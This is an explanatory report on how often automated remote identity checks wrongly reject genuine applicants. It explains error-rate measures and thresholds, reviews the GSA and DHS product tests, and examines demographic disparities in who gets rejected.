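# False rejections in automated identity checks: how often they happen, who pays for them and how to audit them

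## What counts as a false rejection?

In an automated identity check, software decides, wholly or in part, whether a person is who they claim to be. Governments run such checks before they pay benefits, banks before they open accounts, and some employers and websites before they let anyone in. In the online version, called remote identity proofing, the person photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two and looks the person up in records. The gatekeeper is the organisation that makes the decision, together with its software. The applicant is anyone trying to get through the check, including people who never become customers or claimants. Many gatekeepers buy the check from a vendor, and an agency or firm that uses a vendor's result is a relying party.

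A false rejection occurs when an automated identity check turns away a genuine applicant, meaning someone who really is the person they claim to be. The opposite error, letting a fraudster through, is a false acceptance. Only identity determines whether an applicant is genuine, so a check that fails to recognise a woman has made a false rejection even if she earns too much to qualify for the benefit she is applying for. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard for these checks, likewise leaves decisions about entitlement out of identity proofing.

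### One check from start to finish

The guidelines divide proofing into three stages: collecting enough information to single out one person, confirming that the documents and details are real, and confirming that the applicant is their rightful owner. Commercial products split these stages into smaller steps and vary the order. Suppose an applicant, Rosa, claims unemployment benefit from home.

She first photographs her driving licence, and the software extracts the printed text and a cropped copy of the portrait. Glare, blur or the lack of a licence can stop her here. The product alone can also be at fault. In a US Department of Homeland Security trial, some products had trouble cropping the portrait from the document, according to Biometric Update's trade-press article *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

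Next the software tests whether the licence is authentic. It checks the layout against the expected format, looks for tampering and for security features, compares the barcode with the printed text, and returns a verdict or a score. A worn or expired licence can fail. Temoshok and colleagues accept that an expired document can still be useful proof and let each provider set its own policy. If Rosa's gatekeeper refuses expired licences, the software has worked as designed, but she is a genuine applicant who could not get through, so hers is a false rejection when counted across the whole process.

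The next step is the selfie. An app typically waits until a face of the right size is in the middle of the frame, then takes the picture itself. Poor light or an unsteady hand can prevent it from capturing a usable image, in which case it outputs nothing.

The liveness check (also called presentation attack detection) uses the selfie or a short video to estimate whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photo, a mask or a forged video. A passive check analyses images already captured, while an active one requires the applicant to blink or move their head, which not everyone can do on cue. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive products in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* and found that low light raised the odds of rejecting a real face about fourfold.

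The next step is face verification, a one-to-one comparison of the live face with the portrait on the licence. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, explains the standard method. The verification software turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the face's distinguishing features, and computes a similarity score for the two lists. An old or tiny portrait can lower Rosa's score.

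The record lookup compares the applicant's name, date of birth, address and a government number with records from sources such as motor vehicle departments or the Social Security Administration. It returns a match, a partial match or no record. People who have recently moved or changed their name, or who have little credit history, are at risk of a false rejection at this step.

The fraud score is based on how long Rosa has had her phone account, whether someone recently moved the number to another device, whether her mailing address is a virtual post office box, and how many applications have come from the same device or internet address. She can fail because she changed phones last week or uses a shared computer, even if everything she stated is true.

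Finally, the gatekeeper combines the results and either accepts her, rejects her, lets her try again, or sends her to a trusted referee, a person trained to help applicants who cannot pass the standard check. A gatekeeper that requires a pass at every step will reject more people than one that lets a strong result offset a weak one.

### The error rates

The false rejection rate is the share of genuine applicants whom the whole process turns away. The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent applicants whom it lets through. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) call the false rejection rate the false negative rate, and they count an error whichever component caused it.

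Two narrower rates describe the face matcher alone. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it accepts. A vendor can have a low false non-match rate and still have a high false rejection rate, because the matcher is only one of several steps in the identity check.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, defines "false reject rate" for biometric transactions only. A reported false reject rate may therefore leave out rejections caused by the document test, the record lookup or the fraud score.

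The false rejection rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Suppose 1,000 genuine people take a selfie, 30 never produce a usable image, and the matcher wrongly rejects 10 of the remaining 970. The false non-match rate among the 970 is 1.0%, but 4% of the original 1,000 have failed. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry body's rules for certifying face checks, a transaction counts as a false rejection when every capture in it fails. The document rates in Temoshok and colleagues, by contrast, cover only documents that the system processed, so they would leave out a licence whose photograph was never processed.

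### What a threshold does

Most of the steps produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the system accepts an applicant. For example, a face matcher might compare ten genuine applicants with their own documents and give them scores of 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.52. Ten impostors holding other people's documents might score 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49, 0.45, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.17.

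| Threshold | Genuine scores rejected | Impostor scores accepted | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.72, 0.66 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.72 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.52, 0.64, 0.71, 0.76, 0.79 | none | 50% | 0% |

No threshold in the table eliminates both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 rejects the last impostor but also three more genuine people. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error does, and to whom. A false non-match rate is close to useless without the false match rate at the same threshold, since any vendor can get the first rate to 0% by accepting everybody.

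Loosening the threshold sometimes makes a system slower to catch intruders, even if it still catches them all. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) concerns software that keeps checking a phone user's face after login, which is a different task from identity proofing. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 cut false rejections from 27 to 10 of 121 recordings of genuine users. The software detected every intruder at both settings, but the average time before the phone locked an intruder out rose from 9 seconds to 20.

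The trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances holds within one product, but one product can be worse than another on both counts. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on the document step in the same Homeland Security trials, where one product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still passed more than 10% of the fakes.

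### How small failures add up

If a genuine applicant must pass every step, and failures at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through is the product of the pass rates. Four steps that each pass 97% of genuine people give:

false rejection rate = 1 − (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 0.115, or 11.5%

Each step looks respectable and the process still turns away about one genuine person in nine.

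The steps in a real identity check differ in how well they perform. In the Homeland Security trials, liveness checks did better than document validation but far worse than face matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. This limits how much a better face matcher can reduce false rejections. With hypothetical pass rates of 90% for the document, 96% for liveness, 99.5% for the face match and 95% for the record lookup, the process rejects 18.3% of genuine people. A perfect face matcher would reduce that to 17.9%.

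Failures at different steps are often not independent. Poor lighting, for example, can spoil the licence photo, the selfie and the liveness check. In the earlier example of four steps that each fail 3% of people, the process rejects 3% overall if the same people fail every step, and 12% if nobody fails more than one. Overlap therefore lowers the total but makes it harder to reduce. When the same people fail all four steps, fixing one step helps none of them, because the other three still reject them.

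Trying again helps less when the conditions that caused the first rejection haven't changed. In tests by Howard and colleagues, one liveness product rejected 66% of real faces photographed in low light with an iPhone 14, compared with 4% with a Samsung Galaxy S22. In office light, it rejected almost nobody on either phone. Someone using that iPhone in a dark flat could therefore try many times and might still be rejected.

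### Attempts, people and exclusions

The rejection rate per attempt doesn't show how many people keep failing after they retry. If a check rejects 10% of genuine attempts and each try is independent, only one person in a thousand will fail three times in a row. But if 8% of people always fail because of their phone or document, and everyone else fails about 2% of the time, the rate per attempt is still about 10%, and 8% of people fail all three tries.

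The gap is easier to see with a whole cohort. Say 1,000 genuine people apply:

- On the first attempt 200 fail, and 50 of them give up.
- The other 150 try again. Of these, 70 fail and 30 of those give up.
- The last 40 make a third attempt, and 30 fail.

With 300 failures in 1,190 attempts, the rejection rate per attempt is 25%. Of the 1,000 people, 110 did not get through, so the rejection rate per person after retries is 11%. A gatekeeper that counts only those who used up all three attempts would report 3%. Suppose 60 of the 110 then reach a trusted referee, who clears 45. That leaves 65 people, so for the same process and the same applicants, the final exclusion rate, the share of genuine applicants who still have not got through after retries, second routes and appeals, is 6.5%.

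For certification, the FIDO Alliance measures false rejections per transaction. A transaction ends when the system answers accept or reject, and it may include several attempts, for instance after a prompt to find better light. The rules also allow at most five transactions in a face check for identity proofing. A published rate per transaction falls somewhere between the rate per attempt and the rate per person.

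A different quantity altogether is the share of rejected people who were genuine. It depends heavily on the base rate of fraud, the share of all applicants who are fraudulent. Take 10,000 applicants and a process that never changes, with a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 20%:

| Base rate of fraud | Genuine people rejected | Fraudsters rejected | Genuine share of rejections |
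|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 995 | 40 | 96% |
| 5% | 950 | 400 | 70% |
| 30% | 700 | 2,400 | 23% |

An agency that receives many fraudulent applications can truthfully say that most of the people it blocked were criminals, even while it rejects one in ten genuine applicants. Conversely, if nearly everyone a service rejects is genuine, the reason may be that few fraudsters apply, so that figure alone doesn't show that the check is unusually inaccurate.

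### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC distinguishes three ways of measuring these errors. In a technology evaluation, researchers run an algorithm on a stored collection of images. This is cheap and repeatable, and it allows the huge numbers of comparisons needed to measure low error rates. *Position* used a public set with only 3,000 different-person pairs. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one of those pairs would be wrongly matched on average, so the paper gave its main results at a rate of one in 100. Howard and colleagues point out that developers may also have already trained their products on public images. Testing on stored images also cannot show whether Rosa would have managed to take the picture.

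A scenario evaluation puts volunteers through a staged version of the process. Fatima and colleagues had 3,991 people try five commercial products on their own phones in their own surroundings. The researchers reviewed every transaction by hand to keep fraud out of the results, so they could be fairly sure that any rejection was a mistake. Howard's team brought 634 paid volunteers to a test site with controlled lighting, which isolates the effect of light but loses the variety of real homes. Test conditions can make a large difference. At the same threshold, the phone-login software in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* rejected no genuine users in controlled recordings but rejected 22.3% of the recordings from everyday use.

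An operational evaluation measures the system in live use, with its real applicants. It has the right people and conditions but usually lacks the truth about who was genuine. What the gatekeeper sees is a mixture:

share of applicants rejected = (1 − base rate) × false rejection rate + base rate × (1 − false acceptance rate)

In the middle row of the table above, that comes to 13.5%. Quite different combinations of fraud and error would produce the same number, and the gatekeeper cannot tell them apart without finding out who some of the rejected people were.

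All three kinds of test miss people who never reach the end. Fatima and colleagues left out volunteers who abandoned the study partway, and acknowledge that their error rates may be too low as a result. Live systems seldom record people who never start because they lack a smartphone or a valid document. Many of the people whom Temoshok and colleagues expect to need a trusted referee are in that position, including homeless people, disaster victims, and those with limited access to computers or the internet. The final exclusion rate also omits them, because it counts only applicants. If 200 more people had needed the service in the cohort above but never applied, 265 out of 1,200 (22%) would have gone without it, and the final exclusion rate would still be 6.5%.

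## How often do remote identity checks reject genuine people?

In the fullest public test of complete products, four of the five products rejected between one in ten and one in six genuine people on a single try, and the fifth rejected more than half. Fatima and colleagues ran the test with the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in and identity service.

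### Five complete products

GSA recruited volunteers between August 2023 and April 2024 through community outreach, social media and survey panels. It aimed for equal numbers from five racial and ethnic groups and identity cards from most US states and territories. Volunteers used their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of the five products, in random order. GSA hid the vendors' branding as far as it could and did not tell volunteers whether a product had accepted them. It also ran known fraudulent transactions at random intervals, so that no vendor could do well by setting its software to accept everybody.

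For the 3,991 people who finished, the false rejection rates were:

| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Margin for comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points |

The researchers calculated the margins to judge whether a product treats some groups worse than others, and the margins are wide because some of the groups are small. The overall rates are much more certain. With close to 4,000 people, chance would move a rate of 10.5% by only about one percentage point either way. Chance therefore doesn't explain why Marmot rejected fewer people than the others, but the rates for Badger, Wombat and Dingo are too close to rank.

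These are rates for a single try. Volunteers never learned the outcome, so nobody tried again after a rejection. A live service that allows several tries would probably reject fewer genuine people. But the rates cover only the photographs, the document test, the liveness check and the face match. A service that adds a record lookup and a fraud score would reject some people who pass everything else. The rates also leave out the volunteers who gave up partway.

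The researchers ran fraudulent transactions but left them out of the results, which is the most serious omission for a gatekeeper. Marmot may have rejected the fewest genuine people because it was the best product, or because it was the most lenient.

The researchers also kept the vendors anonymous. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a 2023 GSA privacy assessment lists TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet as suppliers to the study. An agency that buys from one of these six cannot tell from the study whether its product rejected 10.5% of genuine people or 53.1%.

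Jay Meier, an executive at FaceTec, which sells competing face-checking software, objected to GSA's choice of vendors. In Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*, he said that GSA is not a testing authority and that it had picked firms that assemble identity checks from other companies' parts instead of firms that make biometric software. Of the six possible vendors, only Incode had submitted its own face matcher to the US government's algorithm tests.

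Meier has a commercial interest, and part of the objection fails. Three of the five products used face matchers that had been through those government tests, and agencies buy the assembled product, which applicants then have to get through. The objection is stronger on how far the results generalise. GSA bought 11 products and used five, chosen for compatibility with its schedule and software. They are not a random sample of the market, and a buyer who chose components carefully might get better results.

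Fatima and colleagues defend even the 10.5% on the grounds that enrolling in person is less convenient, and that checks asking only for a name, birth date and social security number are easier to defraud. That is a fair defence of using the technology at all, but it does little for a genuine applicant if the organisation offers no other way to enrol.

### The missing breakdown

GSA had promised to show where in the process people failed, including which step had the highest rate of false rejections. Its research team also planned to check whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. GSA first planned to publish the study in 2023 (Government Executive, 2023), but after recruitment ended, its *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* gave 2025 as the date for the full peer-reviewed results.

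The 2024 paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, but the step-by-step analysis seems never to have been published. GSA has archived the page where it made the promise. Specialists writing in 2026 still cite the 2024 paper, including Howard and colleagues and SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory works on the Department of Homeland Security's identity tests, in its short article *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). So there is still no public account of how many of Marmot's rejections came from the document, the selfie, the liveness check or the face match.

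### The 2025 Rally, step by step

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested the steps separately. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, vendors submitted products for one or more of three tracks: face matching, document checking and liveness. DHS set a minimum standard, which it calls a threshold, and a stricter goal for each measure. It gave the products code names, and most of the vendors that have since identified themselves did well.

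Sixteen face-matching products compared selfies with the portraits on state-issued identity cards in a test with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by one of the entrants, lists the standards. The minimum standard allowed a product to reject at most 5% of genuine pairs, fail to process at most 5% of selfies and 5% of document images, and accept at most 0.05% of impostors. The goals were at most 1% for each of the first three rates and 0.01% for impostors. DHS scored errors on genuine people using each product's worst combination of phone and state.

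Biometric Update reported that ten of the 16 products met every minimum and five met every goal. Three rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist who worked on the tests, said that poor configuration or trouble processing the images might explain the high error rates. The differences among the leading products are tiny. In its worst combination, Paravision failed to process one of 298 document images (0.34%), so one more failure would have doubled the rate.

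DHS usually pairs impostors with victims at random in its tests, but a thief can choose a victim who looks similar. When DHS paired people of similar age, sex and race, the median product's false match rate rose about elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 products kept their rates acceptable. Raising the threshold to keep out lookalikes would reject more genuine people.

Document checking was the weakest step. Four of the seven products exceeded the maximum error rate of 10% for genuine documents and five exceeded it for fakes, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, an announcement by Microblink, the vendor with the best overall result.

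Accounts differ on which documents DHS used. Biometric Update reported that they came from Maryland and California, while Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC. An earlier DHS test found that results depended on the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the card, so a product that does well on two states' licences may do worse on the rest.

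Physical licences contribute to false rejections. Their security features were not necessarily designed to be checked through a phone camera, as Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025) points out.

According to Paravision (2026), DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness products with 645 volunteers and three classes of attack, from printouts and screen replays up to specialised hardware. Only two of the six active products met the minimum for accepting real faces.

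Eight of the 12 passive products met that minimum, but only one of the 12, made by Paravision, met the minimum for stopping attacks. According to the company, the next-best passive product let through roughly 14% of attacks, about eight times as many as Paravision's. Most passive products therefore had low rejection rates but weak protection against attacks.

The products with published rates on both sides, plus the document checker that rejected nearly everything, compare as follows:

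| Step | Product | Genuine rejected | Fraudulent accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | Paravision | under 0.08% | under 0.01% | Biometric Update |
| Face match | Shufti | under 0.68% | under 0.01% | Biometric Update |
| Document | Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% | Microblink |
| Document | Incode | 0.6% | 13.8% | Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* |
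| Document | unnamed | over 97% | over 10% | Biometric Update |
| Liveness, passive | Paravision | under 0.5% | 1.7% | Biometric Update |
| Liveness, active | Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% | Biometric Update |
| Liveness, active | Identy.io | 6% | 0% | Biometric Update |

The false matches in the face-match rows involved randomly paired impostors. Against lookalikes, Shufti's product made 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts (0.02%), twice the DHS goal.

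Incode's document checker had the lowest false rejection rate of the seven, but it accepted about one fake in seven.

### Why an accurate face matcher isn't enough

The best-known accuracy figures in this industry come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, NIST runs vendors' algorithms on stored photographs, including visa photos, border photos and mugshots. By March 2026 vendors had submitted more than 350 algorithms for one-to-one comparison.

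An algorithm from Iris ID ranked just above the middle of that field, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In its best category, comparing one border photo with another, it came 112th and wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs. NIST had set the threshold to accept only one impostor in a million, a hundred times stricter than the one in 10,000 that DHS used. At the DHS setting, the same algorithm would reject fewer genuine people.

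Vendors can also improve their algorithms quickly. Entrust's matcher climbed from 289th to 178th place in the January 2026 update of NIST's comparison of visa photos with border photos, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

NIST tests only the matching algorithm, but organizations that use identity checks can easily mistake its scores for evidence about the whole check. When the GSA results came out, a GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that Login.gov's vendor used one of the highest-performing algorithms in NIST's tests. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how well the whole check works.

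The GSA study shows that a product with a NIST-tested matcher can still reject many genuine people. Three of its five products used algorithms that NIST had tested. At most one of those three can have been Hedgehog, so at least two rejected between 10% and 16% of genuine people. If Marmot's matcher wrongly rejected 0.7% of genuine people, about the rate Shufti reported in the Rally, it would account for only one in fifteen of Marmot's rejections.

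Errors in the matching step often happen before the software compares the two faces. In DHS's earlier round of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, 55% of the errors in the matching track happened while the software was extracting the face from the document, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reported that many products had trouble when the portrait was rotated. People photograph their licences at all angles, whereas a visa or border photo usually reaches the algorithm upright.

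### Dim rooms and unaided selfies

DHS's earlier liveness test used well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision. Howard and colleagues measured how much worse passive liveness checks perform without those conditions. They collected images in September 2024 on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, and ran them through nine products, eight of which were already in live use. The vendors had configured all nine to reject 1% of real faces.

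In two of the three conditions, a member of staff guided the volunteer, checked the picture and asked for another if it was poor. One of these used office lighting of more than 600 lux, and the other was nearly dark, at 20 lux or less. In the third condition, volunteers worked alone in a bright room, following instructions on the screen while an app took the picture automatically.

| Condition | Average share of real faces rejected | Median | Products at or below 3% on all three phones |
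|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Bright light, alone | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, with staff | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. To describe a more typical product, the researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between vendors and between phones. In that model, a typical product rejects 1.4% of real faces in office light with staff present, 2.8% when people do the check alone and 5.4% in near darkness.

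Many applicants at home in the evening are working alone in the dark, but Howard and colleagues didn't test that combination. If the effects of working alone and of darkness simply combined in their model, the typical product would reject about 10% of real faces. That is an extrapolation, and the rate in a real test could be higher or lower.

The phone mattered nearly as much as the vendor. One product rejected 3% of faces on the iPhone with staff help and 39% on the same phone without it. Another rejected none on the Galaxy with staff help and 21% without it. Vendors can't test their products on all of the thousands of phone models in use, so some applicants will have a phone the vendor has never tested.

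One product rejected at most 2% of real faces on every phone and in every condition tested, so high rejection rates in bad light are not inevitable. But the researchers measured only errors on real faces, so it isn't clear how many masks or printed photos that product would have let through. They also warn that, because nearly all users are genuine, an organisation whose product rejects many of them in bad light will be under pressure to loosen its settings, which would weaken its protection against attacks in good light too.

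### Putting the steps together

These step-by-step rates are enough to explain the GSA results. Take a matcher that wrongly rejects 0.7% of genuine people, a liveness check that rejects 2.8% when people work alone, and a document check that rejects 7%. The last figure is an assumption, between Microblink's 3.15% and the DHS limit of 10%. If failures at the three steps are independent:

false rejection rate = 1 − (0.993 × 0.972 × 0.93) = 0.102, or 10.2%

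That is close to Marmot's 10.5%, and every component in the example would have met the DHS minimum for genuine users. A system whose components only just met it, wrongly rejecting 10% of documents, 5% of faces at the liveness check and 5% at the match, would reject 18.8% of genuine users.

Better components would greatly reduce false rejections. Combining Microblink's document check with Paravision's liveness check and face matcher would give a false rejection rate of about 3.7%, based on their rates in the Rally. The document check would cause more than four-fifths of these rejections. The 3.7% estimate is optimistic because it assumes the components would work as well together, on applicants' own phones, as they did separately in the Rally.

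DHS has published similar combined figures from its earlier round of tests. Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometric and identity technology centre, told Nextgov/FCW that 5% of more than 3,000 combinations let genuine people through at least 90% of the time. According to SAIC, the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services and so has a commercial interest in reporting poor results, but it attributes the figures to a DHS technical paper.

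The 46% is hard to reconcile with the GSA study, where the median product accepted 85%. Part of the explanation must be that DHS combined every component with every other, including the bad ones. One face matcher in that round matched nobody, so every combination that included it accepted nobody. A vendor would notice such a fault before selling the product.

Document checks probably explain most of the remaining failures, because more than half of the matchers in the earlier round succeeded over 99% of the time and the median passive liveness check rejected no real faces. DHS withheld the detailed document results because the error rates were so large that publishing them might have helped fraudsters. The GSA figure is the better guide for a relying party choosing a product, because it describes products that companies actually sold.

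Live services cannot easily supply a better figure, because they seldom know which applicants are genuine. Vemury said that companies often don't know how well their own products work and rely on customers to tell them how much fraud gets through and how many real people are blocked. Customers may not know either, since they can easily assume that everyone the software rejected was a fraudster, and it is hard to tell a failed attack from a person who gave up. Pass rates from live services are therefore weaker evidence than these tests, whoever publishes them.

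## Which groups are rejected more often, and why?

Of the five products in the GSA study, one rejected Black volunteers and volunteers with the darkest skin unusually often, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander volunteers unusually rarely. For the other three, the researchers' test found no group with a rejection rate unusually far from the average. That test can miss large gaps, so passing it is weak evidence that a product works equally well for everyone.

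Fatima and colleagues asked volunteers to describe themselves. Each chose one of five racial or ethnic groups and a shade on the Monk scale, a chart of ten human skin colours that the researchers merged into three bands. They also divided volunteers by sex and into three age bands (18 to 30, 31 to 50, and 51 or older). Too few people gave their gender as "other" for a separate analysis. That makes 13 groups, and the researchers compared each group's false rejection rate with the product's overall rate:

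| Product | Overall rate | Range the researchers counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black, and darkest skin band (both above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | none |

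The paper gives the top of Hedgehog's range as 63.1%, but the overall rate and margin it reports add up to 61.3%, so two digits are probably swapped.

Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black volunteers. If Black volunteers made up exactly a fifth of the sample, as GSA intended, Dingo rejected at most 14.4% of everyone else, so it rejected Black volunteers at least 1.47 times as often. By the same calculation, Wombat rejected under 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander volunteers and at least 15.8% of everyone else.

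Dingo also rejected more than 21.3% of the volunteers in the darkest skin band. Many of them must also be in the Black group, and the researchers didn't separate the two effects, so it isn't clear whether skin tone itself or something else that varies with race caused the difference.

According to FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates*, earlier GSA tests found that major commercial face-matching products rejected African Americans disproportionately often. In the later study, only one product in five clearly did so. No product's rejection rate for either sex or any age band fell outside its range.

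### How the test decides

Some difference between groups will always appear by chance, so the researchers needed to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. They used a method called bootstrapping, which works like this for each product:

1. Calculate the rejection rate for all volunteers and for each of the 13 groups.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the volunteers, putting each person back after each draw. Some people will appear several times and others not at all. Each person keeps their own result and their own race, sex, age and skin band.
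3. Recalculate every group's rate in the new sample and measure how far it has moved from that group's original rate. Keep only the largest movement among the 13.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times.
5. Take a value near the top of those thousand largest movements. This is the margin.
6. Add the margin to the overall rate and subtract it. Any group outside that range is "inequitable".

Keeping only the largest movement in step 3 limits false alarms. Thirteen separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 49% chance of producing at least one if they were independent. The method keeps the chance for the whole set of groups at about 5%.

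The calculation, as the paper describes it, may be even stricter, making the published margins slightly wider than they need to be. It uses the 97.5th percentile of the largest movements, ignoring whether each movement was up or down. When direction is ignored, the 95th percentile is enough for a 95% range.

The drawback of this caution is that every group gets the same wide margin. The smallest groups largely determine its width because their rates are the most erratic. Only 576 people were in the darkest skin band.

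### What "equitable" can hide

A product counts as equitable if every group falls inside its range. This is the researchers' own test, separate from the official limit on group differences. Marmot, the best product, would still have passed if it had rejected 14.9% of women and 6.1% of men, which would mean rejecting women more than twice as often. There is no sign that it did.

The test could also easily miss a gap affecting people with dark skin. If Marmot's true rejection rate for the darkest band were 14%, a third higher than its overall rate, the chance of measuring a rate above the 15% limit with 576 people would be only about one in four. Halving the margin of error would take roughly four times as many people in each small group.

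Badger's clean result is even weaker evidence of equal treatment. Badger and Wombat had almost the same overall rejection rate, but Badger's margin was 7.9 points and Wombat's was 4.9. The researchers removed some volunteers from some vendors' results, so Badger's margin was probably wider because its sample was much smaller. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group and 7% of another without being flagged.

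A product can treat groups equally and still reject genuine people often. Hedgehog rejected more than half of them, and no group's rejection rate was outside the product's range. Fatima and colleagues counted only Marmot and Badger as equitable, and described Hedgehog as the least reliable product.

The researchers also reported that the rates for the darkest skin band were just below the upper limit for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger, which the table does not show. Including Dingo, four of the five products had high rates for this group. The four results are not independent, since the same people used all the products with the same phones and documents. Even so, the evidence that darker-skinned people fail more often is stronger than the single flagged product suggests.

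Excluding volunteers who dropped out could also distort the comparison. If older people dropped out more often, the study would understate any age gap.

### Cameras and dark skin

GSA's promised step-by-step analysis was also meant to cover group differences and might have explained Dingo's results. Without it, the evidence about causes comes mainly from tests of separate components.

Poor photography is the best-documented cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of group differences in face matching, gives two examples of how it raises false non-match rates. Poor lighting can under-expose a dark-skinned face or over-expose a fair one, and a camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall or very short person photographs the face at a tilt. Such photos contain less of the detail the matcher needs, so two photos of the same person get a lower similarity score.

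MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that some camera systems in a DHS test had trouble correctly exposing photos of darker-skinned people and, to a lesser extent, people with extremely light skin. In an earlier DHS test, three quarters of all errors happened while the system was taking the photo and the rest during matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*.

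Selfies are harder to control than photos from a fixed camera. In the earlier DHS test of selfie matching, 16 products processed selfies from three phones, making 48 combinations. With controlled selfies, 44 combinations had processing failure rates of 1% or less in every demographic group. With uncontrolled selfies, 41 did, and Biometric Update reported that some combinations made more errors on men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin. The median error rate was still 0%. Good software can evidently handle all these faces, and the differences come from particular products.

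The matching step on its own produced small gaps. With controlled selfies, the median false non-match rate was highest for Black participants, at 0.35%. With uncontrolled selfies, it was highest for people aged 31 to 45, at 0.19%. Dingo rejected Black volunteers at a rate at least 5.5 percentage points above its average, so a typical matcher from the DHS test could explain only a small part of that gap. Either Dingo's matcher was much worse than the matchers in that test, or most of the extra rejections came from the photographs, the document check or the liveness check.

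Image-quality checks may add to the problem. Some software scores each photo and rejects those below a minimum before trying to match them. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that, in tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency, poor quality scores did not always predict matching failures. A system that relies on these scores may therefore reject people its matcher would have recognised. If the software gives dark images lower scores, the people wrongly rejected will more often have dark skin.

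### The portrait on the document

The software compares the selfie with a small printed portrait, often behind a security pattern, which the applicant has photographed with a phone. Before matching can start, it has to find the face on the document and turn it into an embedding.

DHS found that processing identity documents was much harder than processing selfies. All 16 products in the earlier round could process selfies, but three failed on more than half of the identity documents. In the 2025 Rally, most products had low failure rates for every group at this step, but Biometric Update reported that a couple of vendors' failures differed between demographic groups. So groups can fail at different rates before the software compares any faces, and a gatekeeper that tests only its matcher will miss this.

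Software settings can also determine who gets a result at all. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, ran a commercial forensic system on passport photos, everyday scenes, surveillance stills and video. With the standard minimum face size, the system found no face in 22% of the images. Lowering the minimum cut that to 3.3%. Surveillance images are an extreme case, but a licence portrait is small too. An evaluation that leaves out images without a detected face will make the service look more reliable than applicants find it.

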